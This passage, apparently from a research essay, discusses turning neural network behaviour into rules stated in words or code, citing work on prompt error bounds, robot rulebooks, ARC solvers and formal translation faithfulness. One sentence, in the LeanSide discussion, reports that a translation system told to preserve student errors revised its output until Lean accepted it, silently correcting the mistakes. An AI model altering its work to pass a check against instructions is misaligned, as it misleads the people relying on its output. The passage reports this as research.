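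According to Schlangen, a truly universal machine of this kind would let an informed layperson get any desirable function by describing it naturally, without tuning the words to the model's quirks. The function would work even for extreme inputs, and rewording the description without changing its meaning would not change the function. The machine would also prevent text inside a case from overriding the rule, a risk created by putting both in the same prompt. In 2024, Schlangen concluded that no such machine existed.

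### Text rules as statistical hypotheses

A rule chosen because it fits a thousand known cases may fit them by luck, and this is more likely the more rules there were to choose from. A network with billions of adjustable weights can compute so many functions that the standard theory often gives no useful guarantee about its errors on new cases. There are far fewer texts, especially if one counts only the likely ones.

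Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, turned this into a guarantee. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with texts. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class and picks the closest. These texts together make up the rule $\theta$. A separate language model, chosen without using the data, assigns $\theta$ a probability $P(\theta)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

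$$R(\theta) \le r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(\theta)} + \log\frac{n}{\delta} + 2}{2n-1}}$$

$r(\theta)$ is the share of errors on the $n$ known cases, and $R(\theta)$ is the expected share on new ones. The logarithms are natural. The bound holds for whichever text someone chooses, even after trying many others on the same cases.

$\delta$ is the total allowed probability of failure. Each text gets a share of $\delta$ in proportion to its probability, and because the probabilities add up to 1, the shares never exceed $\delta$ in total. An improbable text gets a tiny share, so it needs a wide safety margin. The term $\log(1/P(\theta))$ is a description length, the length of the message needed to convey the text to someone who has the same language model. Each further word usually adds to this length, and an unexpected word adds more than an expected one.

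For a worked example, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report the log-probabilities of several prompts for detecting hate speech. "Is this hate speech?" has a log-probability of −17.4. A 30-word question about hatred or prejudice towards specific groups has −83.3. Suppose that each gets 10% of the known cases wrong, and set $\delta$ to 0.05. With 1,000 known cases, the short prompt's margin is

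$$\sqrt{\frac{17.4 + 9.9 + 2}{1999}} \approx 0.121$$

so its error on new cases is at most about 22%. Other numbers of cases give these limits:

| Known cases | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 31.8% |
| 10,000 | 14.0% | 17.0% |

The actual bounds can be tight when there is plenty of data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, handwritten prompts had a test error of 25.6%, and the bound was 31.9%. A cruder bound based only on the length of the prompts was 44.8%. The best earlier comparable bound, which applied to a network's weights, was 93%.

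The bound is loose when there is little data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Akinwande and colleagues chose prompts using 20 examples per class and got a bound of 63.4%, while the actual test error was 13.8%. A standard classifier trained on the same CLIP features was more accurate, with an error of only 3.8%, but its bound was above 100% and so guaranteed nothing.

Madras and colleagues tightened the bound for small samples by first giving the language model a sentence about the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. Using a related formula and only 150 to 300 examples, they got a best bound of 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. They had chosen the 30-word prompt for accuracy alone. It made fewer errors than the short prompt on the known cases (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on the test (14.1% against 11.2%). The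 theory would lead us to expect this, although the margins of error overlap.

The guarantee assumes that the known cases are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, so it doesn't cover a hospital with different patients or equipment. It also assumes that the model that applies the text did not train on the cases used to choose the text. Akinwande and colleagues couldn't confirm this for CLIP, because its training data are not public. The guarantee covers a text together with the model that applies it, so anyone who changes the model has to count the errors again. It also doesn't require the text to make sense, so a text can have a good guarantee and still explain nothing. When the researchers had a computer search for prompts word by word, penalizing improbable words did little to make the results more coherent.

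The same bound can be applied to distillation. If the teacher's outputs replace the correct answers, $R(\theta)$ becomes the share of new cases on which the verbal law and the teacher disagree, which is one minus fidelity. Running the teacher on more inputs is then an easy way to increase $n$, as long as those inputs resemble the ones that matter. The bound is a good reason to prefer a short text to another set of weights, but not to prefer words to code, since a language model can assign probabilities to programs as well.

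### A rulebook for a robot model

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) distilled a rulebook from a network. They worked with vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and output a robot's movements. These models are sensitive to wording. One of them, π0.5, turned on a simulated stove every time it was told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

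The researchers first collected evidence from another such model, π0. A language model rephrased the instructions for many tasks, and the researchers scored the resulting 5,453 pairs of task and phrasing. For eight tasks, the score was the success rate over 36 simulated attempts. The other tasks had no simulation, so their score was based on how far the model's gripper commands differed from those in recorded expert demonstrations. This measure had a correlation of 0.54 with actual success.

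Claude then turned the evidence into rulebooks of 10 to 20 rules. Three instances of Claude each drafted rules from a different angle, a fourth criticized the drafts, and a fifth combined them. One rule was to keep "plate" and never write "dish", and another was to keep "coke" and never write "cola", "soda" or just "can". The rules describe only the network's behaviour, because Claude saw inputs and scores but not the network's weights.

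To test the rulebooks, Watts and Cui used 12 tasks that they had set aside before gathering any evidence for the rules. A language model rewrote each instruction once according to the rules, and the unchanged π0 then carried it out. These are the results with Claude doing the rewriting and the best type of rulebook. The last column gives the relative gain over rewriting by the same model without the rules:

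| Instructions | Success, unchanged | Success, with rules | Gain due to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately convoluted | 24.5% | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| Written by people | 23.0% | 28.0% | 11.2% |
| Written by a language model | 26.0% | 31.3% | 4.7% |

Across the three models that did the rewriting, the rules raised the success rate by 16% to 27% relative to unchanged instructions. That is a gain of four to seven percentage points, and the robot still failed most of the time. For ordinary phrasings, much of the gain came from the rewriting itself rather than the rules, and the 4.7% in the last row could be due to chance. The robot succeeded 36.1% of the time when given the benchmark's own instructions without rewriting.

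The rules carried over to new models as well as new tasks. Gemini and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gained about as much as Claude did from rulebooks Claude wrote. Some of the rules, such as changing "onto" to "on", are simple enough for a search-and-replace program. Others require knowledge of the language, such as the rule against swapping a common noun for a closely related one.

Watts and Cui repeated the study on π0.5 with new rulebooks. Success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its final stage of training and didn't change on other tasks. A few repairs had large effects. For example, replacing "hot plate" and similar terms with "stove" raised success by 45 points on the roughly 9 of 200 phrasings that contained them.

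These tests, all in simulation, show that the rules are useful, but they don't measure fidelity, because nobody asked a scoring model to use the rulebook to predict how often the robot would succeed with a given phrasing. Some of the network's reactions would also be hard to cover with a general rule. For example, adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. In the π0.5 study, a prompt that required every rule to hold on all tasks produced a rulebook that changed little and brought no improvement. The rulebooks that worked came from prompts asking for rules that help on average.

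## The case for stating a rule in words and code together

Watts and Cui's rule about changing "onto" to "on" works equally well as a sentence and as a line of code. Supporters of the third position would write both, for complicated rules as well as simple ones like this. They use sentences to propose and explain rules, since a language model can quickly write many plausible rules that people can read. They use programs to specify exactly what a rule predicts and to test it, since a computer can run a program on every example.

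### Hypothesis Search

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, tested on ARC puzzles. GPT-4 received a puzzle's example grids and wrote 64 candidate rules in English. Turning one rule into programs and testing them could cost $1.50, so GPT-4 condensed the 64 rules into eight and wrote eight Python programs for each. The system ran all 64 programs on the examples. If none reproduced every example, GPT-4 received the errors and revised its programs, for up to three rounds. The program that got the most examples right supplied the answer for the new grid. Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis, by contrast, edits programs directly without first writing rules in English.

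The researchers also tried leaving out the words, the code or both. They used ARC, a version of ARC with a single row of cells, and a set of tasks in which a hidden procedure turns one list of numbers into another:

| Form of the rule | ARC | One-row ARC | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4 answers directly) | 17% | 39.6% | 31% |
| Words only | 19% | not tested | not tested |
| Code only | 23% | 61.1% | 59% |
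| Words, then code | 30% | 73.1% | 69% |

The ARC results are strong evidence for including code. Even with rules written by people, GPT-4 solved 19% of the puzzles when it had to apply the rules from the words alone. It solved 45% when it turned those rules into programs.

The evidence that the words help is more mixed. On ARC they seem to add seven points, but the full system revised its programs and the code-only version apparently didn't. Before revision, the full system scored 24%, one point more than code alone. The gains of 12 and 10 points on the other two sets are more convincing, because there the code-only version had at least as many programs to choose from. On a fourth set, of spreadsheet-style text edits, GPT-4 scored 94.3% with or without the words.

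These results are out of date, since Qwen3.5-27B solved about four fifths of LeGris and colleagues' training puzzles, which come from the same half of ARC. The 2023 experiment shows that GPT-4 was better at writing Python than at following a rule, but this may not be true of current models.

### A description and a program in every hypothesis

A few examples usually fit more than one rule, so it makes sense to keep several and track how probable each one is. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, use this idea to model how people learn rules from examples that arrive one at a time. Each hypothesis $h$ is a pair, an English description and a Python implementation. After $T$ examples $e_1, \dots, e_T$, its probability is

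$$p(h \mid e_{1:T}) \propto p(h) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(e_t \mid h)$$

The prior $p(h)$ is how plausible the hypothesis is before any examples are seen, and it depends only on the description. For rules about numbers it is proportional to $e^{-w}$, where $w$ is the number of words, so each extra word makes a hypothesis about 2.7 times less probable. The likelihood $p(e_t \mid h)$ depends only on the program. Apart from a factor shared by every hypothesis, it is 0.99 if the program accepts the example and 0.01 if it doesn't, which allows for a 1% chance that an example is wrong.

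Suppose that the numbers 30, 31, 33 and 24 arrive in that order, and that the learner is considering just three hypotheses:

| Description | Program | After 30 | After 31 | After 33 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| numbers around 30 | `abs(n - 30) <= 5` | 46.8% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 6.5% |
| multiples of 3 | `n % 3 == 0` | 46.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| numbers between 20 and 40 | `20 <= n <= 40` | 6.3% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 87.0% |

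All three programs accept 30, so at first their relative probabilities depend only on the length of their descriptions. The longest description has two extra words, so it starts with $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, times the weight of each of the others. The next number, 31, is not a multiple of 3, so the multiples-of-3 hypothesis becomes 99 times less probable relative to the other two. All three programs accept 33, so it changes nothing. The first program rejects 24 because it is six away from 30, and the longest description becomes the most probable.

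A real learner can't list every possible sentence, so the model keeps a small pool of hypotheses. When an example arrives, GPT-4 proposes new pairs based on the current pool and all the examples so far. A computer then weights the pairs by the formula, drops improbable ones and copies probable ones. Some of the same researchers had introduced this procedure in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024).

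The small pool matters because people's guesses depend on the order of the examples, while the formula gives the same result in any order. After 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39, people tend to stay with numbers around 30. If 31 comes second to last instead, they settle on multiples of 3 and ignore 31. The model reproduces this because a hypothesis favoured early on can fill the pool and influence later proposals. People stick to their first idea even more when they have to memorize other numbers at the same time, and cutting the pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 has the same effect on the model.

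Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested their model on 250 procedures for lists of numbers, which people had learned from examples. An earlier model searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example, in a programming language designed for the purpose. The new model made only five proposals per example but predicted far better which procedures people would find hard. It also matched people's learning curves best on 70 of the 100 easier procedures.

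The comparison of five with 500,000 leaves out the enormous amount of text and code that GPT-4 learned from before making its proposals, so it shows that the search is efficient but not that the whole method needs few resources. It also concerns people, and a bias towards rules with short English descriptions may suit human learners better than it suits a network trained on raw data. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, found direct evidence of this bias. In a forerunner of the model, replacing English hypotheses with Python ones made its predictions of human judgements much worse, even after Ellis tuned the Python version to human data.

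### When nobody can write the program

In another experiment, Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a shopping assistant that asks a customer questions to find the right product. The hypotheses are products, such as brands of shampoo, and each example is a question with the customer's answer. No general Python program can work out how well a shampoo fits an answer in ordinary English, so the researchers had a language model estimate the likelihood instead. The assistant still asked more informative questions than a language model without the probability calculations, and found the preferred product more often.

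This is a large concession, because the code was meant to fix what a hypothesis predicts, and here the prediction depends on a scoring model again. The researchers accept that words alone or code alone may be enough in some domains. Splitting a rule between words and code requires data that a short program can work with, such as numbers, lists and small grids. The X-ray rules about "opacities" would have the same problem as the shampoo example, because the program would first have to find the opacities.

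Code also doesn't remove the imprecision of English where it is available. Ellis wrote that translating hypotheses into Python had only deferred that problem.

### When the words and the code disagree

In the example above, the program for "numbers around 30" accepts numbers within five of 30. If GPT-4 had written `<= 10`, the program would have accepted 24, and the hypothesis would have ended at 87.3% instead of 6.5%, with the same description and prior. A person who reads only the description can't tell which program produced the predictions.

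The formula does not compare the description with the program. Suppose GPT-4 adds a fourth pair, "multiples of 3" with the program `n % 3 == 0 or n == 31`. This pair has the prior of a three-word description, and its program accepts all four numbers, so it ends with 87% of the probability even though the description does not match the program. Such a mismatch is less likely in Ellis's version, because each sentence has one fixed translation. It is more likely in Hypothesis Search, because GPT-4 revises its programs until they fit the examples, even if they no longer fit the sentence.

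Translating a rule from words into code can fail even when the translation is honest. GPT-4 found a correct verbal rule for 49 of the 100 ARC puzzles, but only 33 of these rules led to a correct program. For one puzzle, a rule written by a person failed because GPT-4 took "color pattern on the left side" to mean the first three columns. GPT-4's own wording, "3x3 colored square", led to a correct program.

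More recent measurements come from software engineering and mathematics, where language models translate English statements into formal ones. A computer can then check a program or proof against the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what its author wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list. If the formal version requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Some of the paper's test cases are in Dafny, a language for programs that a computer can prove correct. In 182 of these, someone had deliberately altered the request or the formal version so that the two no longer matched, and all 182 still passed the computer's check.

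*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often this happens by accident. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had language models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 of the 29.5 points of difference were real errors. One statement was about sets of matrices that contain the products and inverses of all their members. Lean's mathematical library sets the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to zero, so the translation also covered the set containing only the zero matrix, for which the statement is false.

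The newest models do much better. A single judge accepted 83.3% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Other language models and Opus itself reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, mistranslations of clear, correct statements seem to be becoming rare.

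Less work exists on false statements, which matter for distillation because a faithful law has to reproduce the network's mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices' sizes no longer matched, and Lean rejected the literal translation. Although the system had been instructed to preserve such mistakes, it revised the translation until Lean accepted it, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake.

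*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. In one example, a translator restricted $x$ to the natural numbers. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so an invalid conclusion became trivially true. The same could happen to a rule such as "a smile makes a face more feminine" if a translator replaced what the network had learned with what is true of faces.

A faulty program can also distort the translation of a correct sentence. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 903 faulty programs, each with the English requirement it failed to meet, and asked for a formal version of the requirement. For each model, only about a quarter of the attempts were both valid and faithful. When a faulty program passed the check against the formal version, the formal version had usually copied the program's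 mistake, as it did in 27 of 33 such cases with GPT-5.5. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current models may do better with it on.

When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages, the number of valid translations rose from 54 to 203, and the number the judges accepted rose from 45 to 127. But the number of valid translations that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

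### Which version is the law

If a formal requirement doesn't match the English one, an engineer can ask the person who wrote the English what they meant. The intended meaning may include things that the words leave out. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A literal translation is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. The translation the paper counts as faithful adds the unstated condition that the set is not empty, which any mathematician would assume.

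When a law is distilled from a network, there is no author to ask whether the description or the program states the intended rule. Researchers can run the network on an input where the two disagree, but this shows only which one predicts the network better on that input. If they measured fidelity by running the program, they tested only the program, and the description needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

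One such test is to translate the program back into English. In Amster and colleagues' method, one language model describes the formal version without seeing the original sentence, and another compares that description with the original. In one case the request was to remove the front element of an array, but the formal version removed the last one. The comparison caught the error because the back-translation mentioned the last element.

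Across four formal languages, the method correctly classified 88% to 93% of pairs, with faithful and unfaithful pairs weighted equally. A single model given both versions and asked whether they matched scored 80% to 84%. Showing the first model the original sentence made the results worse, probably because it biased the model's output toward that sentence. With the strongest judge, a variant that also gave the judge the formal text had no advantage over a well-instructed single model.

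Back-translation would easily expose the program that accepts multiples of 3 and also 31. It would be less decisive for `abs(n - 30) <= 5`, which becomes "numbers from 25 to 35". That may or may not be a fair rendering of "numbers around 30", because the original sentence doesn't specify how far "around" extends.

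## What each medium can say briefly, and how its parts combine

What a medium can express depends on the vocabulary it starts with and on how it builds larger statements out of smaller ones. English starts with hundreds of thousands of words, many of them names for things that people learned to recognize by looking. Python starts with numbers, text, lists and a few dozen keywords, and anyone who needs a function for finding opacities has to write it. Python also has no equivalent of the word "around", so a programmer has to choose a bound such as 5 or 10. But a rule with many nested conditions is easy to lay out in Python and soon becomes unreadable as an English sentence.

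### Whether anything is beyond words

In *The Concept of Truth in Formalized Languages* (1933), the logician Alfred Tarski wrote that everyday language differs from scientific languages in being universal. He thought it would go against the spirit of everyday language if a word in another language could not be translated into it. He also thought this universality led to paradoxes, because people who can talk about anything can talk about the truth of their own sentences. They can write "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Tarski therefore gave up on a consistent definition of truth for everyday language and worked on restricted formal languages instead.

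The philosopher Jerrold Katz explicitly defended a similar thesis, which he called effability. It holds that every natural language has a sentence to express every thought. If a language lacks a word, its speakers can explain the idea at length or coin a term. The main objection is that a sentence rarely contains a whole thought. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in *Relevance* (1986) that hearers have to work out much of what a speaker means from the situation. Someone who says "he has left" is thinking of a particular man, and replacing "he" with a description changes the thought, since the speaker may not know whether the description fits. Another objection is that there are too few sentences. One could in principle list all finite sentences, but Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers, so most real numbers have no sentence of their own.

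Neither objection matters much for distillation. A law that has to work on new cases for any reader shouldn't rely on words like "he". And a trained network has a finite number of weights, each stored to a finite precision, so a patient person could read them all out and explain what to do with them. Python can express any computation too, and *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for ARC puzzles partly for that reason. Only equations are more limited, at least if they are built from a fixed list of operations and contain no loops.

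Reading out the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at one per second would take about 220 years. A description that long isn't useful, so it makes sense to compare natural language, equations and programs by what each can express briefly.

### Description length and the size of the reader

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let $x$ be a string of symbols, such as the list of a teacher model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and let $K_U(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the computer $U$ print $x$. This length depends on the programming language that $U$ accepts. The invariance theorem limits how much it can depend on it. For any two universal computers $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

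$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

To prove this, we write an interpreter in the language of $U$ that runs programs meant for $V$, and attach the shortest $V$-program for $x$. The combined program makes $U$ print $x$, and it is longer than the $V$-program only by $c$, the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every $x$. An interpreter between two ordinary programming languages may take thousands of lines, but that hardly matters if $x$ is long and complicated.

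This seems to imply that the choice of medium is unimportant. But now let $V$ be a language model that reads English. For the detector from FIND, the $V$-program contains the phrase "related to road transport", which takes 200 bits at eight bits per character. To run it in Python, the interpreter has to contain the language model. A small one has 7 billion parameters, and at 16 bits each they take up

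$$7 \times 10^9 \times 16 = 1.12 \times 10^{11} \text{ bits}$$

or 14 gigabytes. The theorem thus guarantees that the shortest Python version is at most about 112 billion bits longer than the English one. The guarantee is correct and gives almost no comfort, because the network that somebody wants to distil may well be smaller than that.

The constant is only an upper limit. A program that recognizes road vehicles surely needs far less than a whole language model, most of which concerns other subjects. Engineers can also cut the total to 28 billion bits by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the shorter program, and nobody has written one by hand.

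Whether to count the reader's size depends on who will use the law. If the same language model is used to interpret a thousand verbal laws, dividing its size among them adds 112 million bits to each. People who already have the model, or who speak English, need only the phrase. The error bound for text rules likewise left out the size of the language model.

In the other direction, $c$ should be tiny if a language model can simulate Python exactly, as the theorem requires, because a prompt can contain a Python program and a request to run it. But a language model has limited room for text and can make mistakes when it works through a long program step by step. It can avoid these problems by using a Python interpreter as a tool, but then the interpreter is doing the calculation.

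### Python and English on the same puzzles

People have built ARC puzzle solvers around each of the two media, which allows a rough comparison. Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 write Python functions, ran them on a puzzle's examples, and put the most accurate ones in the prompts for the next generation of functions. The system wrote up to 500 functions per puzzle and solved 53.6% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set.

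About ten months later Berman gave up Python after finding that many rules in the newer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which combine more steps, would need "unwieldy, brittle code". *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes almost the same evolutionary method with English instructions in place of functions. Grok-4 writes 30 instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of Grok-4 then apply each instruction to the examples as if they were the test, and the instruction is scored on the accuracy of the resulting grids. If none is perfect, the system revises the best ones, up to a total of 40. It solved 79.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% of ARC-AGI-2, where the previous record was 25%.

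Berman changed the language model along with the medium, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difference came from English and how much from Grok-4. A change of model can have an effect this large. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) used only Python and trained open models on their own attempts. Scores on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose from 1–2% without search to 14–26% with a search through thousands of programs, and the best trained system reached 52%.

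Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a system that returns to Python but asks the language model to describe the rule in English before writing the code. Imbue also tried evolving English rules alone and saw no significant gain, while the cost of running the language model rose a lot, presumably because a model has to read the English rule again for every grid. This comparison is closer to a fair test of the two media than Berman's results are, but Imbue gives no figures for it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Python system solved 95.1% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, against 88.1% for the model alone. With the weaker Kimi K2.5, the score rose from 12.1% to 34.0%.

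In one of Imbue's puzzles, a short phrase covers cases that a program can miss. In each of the three examples, a red line divides the grid and there is a pattern to its left. In the grids to be solved, one dividing line is yellow and doesn't reach all the way across, and another is green with the pattern on its right. The phrase "the dividing line" covers all of them. A program needs a rule for finding the line, and one that looks for red cells works on every example but fails on the new grids. Imbue discourages such programs by basing a small part of each program's score on simplicity, which means fewer fixed numbers and colours and less code. Among programs that fit all the examples, the simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right on the new grids.

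Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* took the preference for short programs much further. Its solver has no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. So some of the puzzles' rules are short even in a small formal vocabulary, but most seem not to be, or the search missed them.

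Li and colleagues tested where code falls short by training two copies of one language model on the same artificial puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program for each puzzle, and the other learned to predict the final grid directly, without stating any rule. The two had similar overall scores but solved mostly different puzzles, and this division stayed much the same when the training was repeated from different random starting points. Programs did better at counting, while direct prediction did better on perceptual questions, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. With more data and computing time, the best program-writing version scored 38%, the best direct-prediction version scored 43%, and the two combined scored 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%.

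The second copy never wrote a rule in any form. Its successes show that some patterns are hard to capture in Python, even with a library of functions for tasks such as detecting symmetry, but they don't show that a sentence would have captured them. A rule can also be short in code but obscure to a person, or the reverse. Li and colleagues found that their models did better than people on the puzzles people find hardest and worse on the easiest.

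ARC-AGI-2 no longer distinguishes good systems from one another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the benchmark's private puzzles in the results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The benchmark's successor, ARC-AGI-3, gives no example pairs and puts the solver in an interactive environment whose rules and goal it has to discover. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard setup and 100% with software that carries its reasoning over from one move to the next. The standard setup lets a model keep notes of its own choosing (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The model may have scored lower under the standard setup because its notes left out something it needed later, though the two setups could differ in other ways.

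### Building large statements from small ones

People can understand new sentences because the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Philosophers call this compositionality and often credit the idea to Frege, who remarked on how many thoughts a language can express with a few syllables. But Frege considered ordinary language too imprecise for logic. The logician Richard Montague disagreed, arguing around 1970 that there is no important theoretical difference between English and the formal languages of logicians.

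Montague treated the meanings of words as mathematical functions. The word "every", for example, takes two sets, $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{every}(A)(B) \text{ is true exactly when } A \subseteq B$$

In "every scooter is fast", $A$ is the set of scooters and $B$ is the set of fast things. Adding "electric" before "scooter" makes $A$ smaller but doesn't change the meaning of "every". A modest number of such definitions is enough to calculate the conditions under which each of an unlimited number of sentences is true.

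Programs combine in the same way, by function composition. If $f$ turns an input into something that $g$ accepts, then $(g \circ f)(x) = g(f(x))$. The rule "take the largest shape and turn it upside down" becomes `flip(largest(grid))`. As long as the functions share no hidden data, `largest` does the same thing wherever it appears, so a programmer can test it once and reuse it. The benefit of composition shows up in the ARC results. Li and colleagues also used another set of puzzles, each illustrating a single concept, on which the program-writing model lost much of its advantage. They attribute this to there being nothing to combine.

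English is less regular outside the fragments that Montague analysed. An electric scooter is both electric and a scooter, but a toy scooter isn't a scooter, and a hot plate isn't a plate. Readers understand phrases like the last two because they have learned them separately, whereas the robot model π0.5 evidently had not learned "hot plate" well.

Exact composition has its own surprises. Suppose that someone takes two of Watts and Cui's replacements, "plate" for "dish" and "stove" for "hot plate", and writes them as rules in Python:

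```python
def plate_rule(text):
    return text.replace("dish", "plate")

def stove_rule(text):
    return text.replace("hot plate", "stove")
```

Applying the plate rule and then the stove rule to "move the hot dish" produces "move the stove", while the opposite order produces "move the hot plate". Each rule works as written, and the error comes from combining them. A person following the same two rules in English would be unlikely to mistake a hot dish for a stove. The code has the advantage that anyone can find the error by running it, and it will behave the same way next time.

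### Exceptions and conflicts

Rules in prose usually have exceptions that the writer left out. "Birds fly" is a reasonable thing to tell someone, and penguins don't refute it. But in classical logic, "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds that don't fly" contradict each other if even one penguin exists, and every statement follows from a contradiction, including false ones about other birds.

Logicians have built formal languages that handle this better. Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, allows rules that hold unless something known stands in the way. Answer-set programming, the language of the rules that Eiter and colleagues distilled for questions about images, offers a simple version:

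```prolog
flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The first line makes a bird fly unless the program can derive that it is abnormal, and the second makes penguins abnormal. Adding ostriches takes another line and no change to the general rule. In ordinary Python, the order of the tests matters. If the test for birds comes first and returns an answer, the program never reaches the exception for penguins. So a formal law can contain defaults and exceptions, but its writer has to state them all, while the English sentence "birds fly" can leave out penguins because its reader already knows about them.

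Prose has no fixed procedure for resolving conflicting rules. Xiao and colleagues' X-ray rule has contradictory clauses about slight asymmetry, but a language model that applies it will still give an answer.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested what models do in such cases, using 444 sets of contradictory instructions, such as to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". All 15 models in the study resolved these conflicts in the same direction. When avoiding a letter clashed with including a word, they included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits clashed with a demand for numbers that add up to a given total, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the demand. These consistent priorities appear nowhere in the instructions, so someone who writes a verbal law can't learn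 them by rereading it.

Formal languages differ in how they handle conflicting rules. If one rule in an answer-set program implies that a bird flies and another implies that it doesn't, the solver reports that there is no consistent answer. A Python function with the same conflict runs whichever branch comes first and gives no warning.

### How errors add up

When a computer runs a program, it carries out each step essentially without error, however many steps there are. A language model that applies a verbal law can make a mistake at any step. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and any one of them spoils the result, then the chance of getting $n$ steps right is $p^n$. For 20 steps at 98% this is

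$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 66.8% | 19.9% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 1.7% |

Overall accuracy depends on whether the steps fail independently. It would stay at 98% if all 20 steps failed on exactly the same cases, but would be 60% if no two steps ever failed on the same case. The effect of a mistake also depends on the structure of the law. In the number game, weighted hypotheses each contribute a little to the prediction, so a mistake about one of them changes the result only slightly, whereas one mistake in a long chain of conditions can make the whole result wrong.

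Several recent studies have measured what happens as the number of instructions grows. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that models remain fairly good at following individual instructions while their success at following all of them together falls. Vasileva measured the decline from one to twelve instructions, with a program checking every result. The instructions ranged from including a given word to writing a palindromic sentence. Averaged over the 15 models, the chance of satisfying any one of $k$ instructions was close to

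$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added instruction made all the others a little harder to follow and gave the models one more thing to get wrong. With eight instructions, the models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time.

For a single model and equally difficult instructions, independence would give $0.41^8$, or less than 0.1%. The actual figure is much higher because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy instructions with hard ones. When Vasileva compared pairs of instructions within each model, failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. The exceptions were instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a wrong number of sentences breaks every instruction that involves counting sentences.

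The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all its instructions less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Success fell most on instructions that require keeping track of something throughout the text, such as never repeating a word, and much less on instructions to include or avoid a particular word. Planning answers first did not change the overall decline, and letting the models correct their work or try five times delayed the collapse by only one or two instructions.

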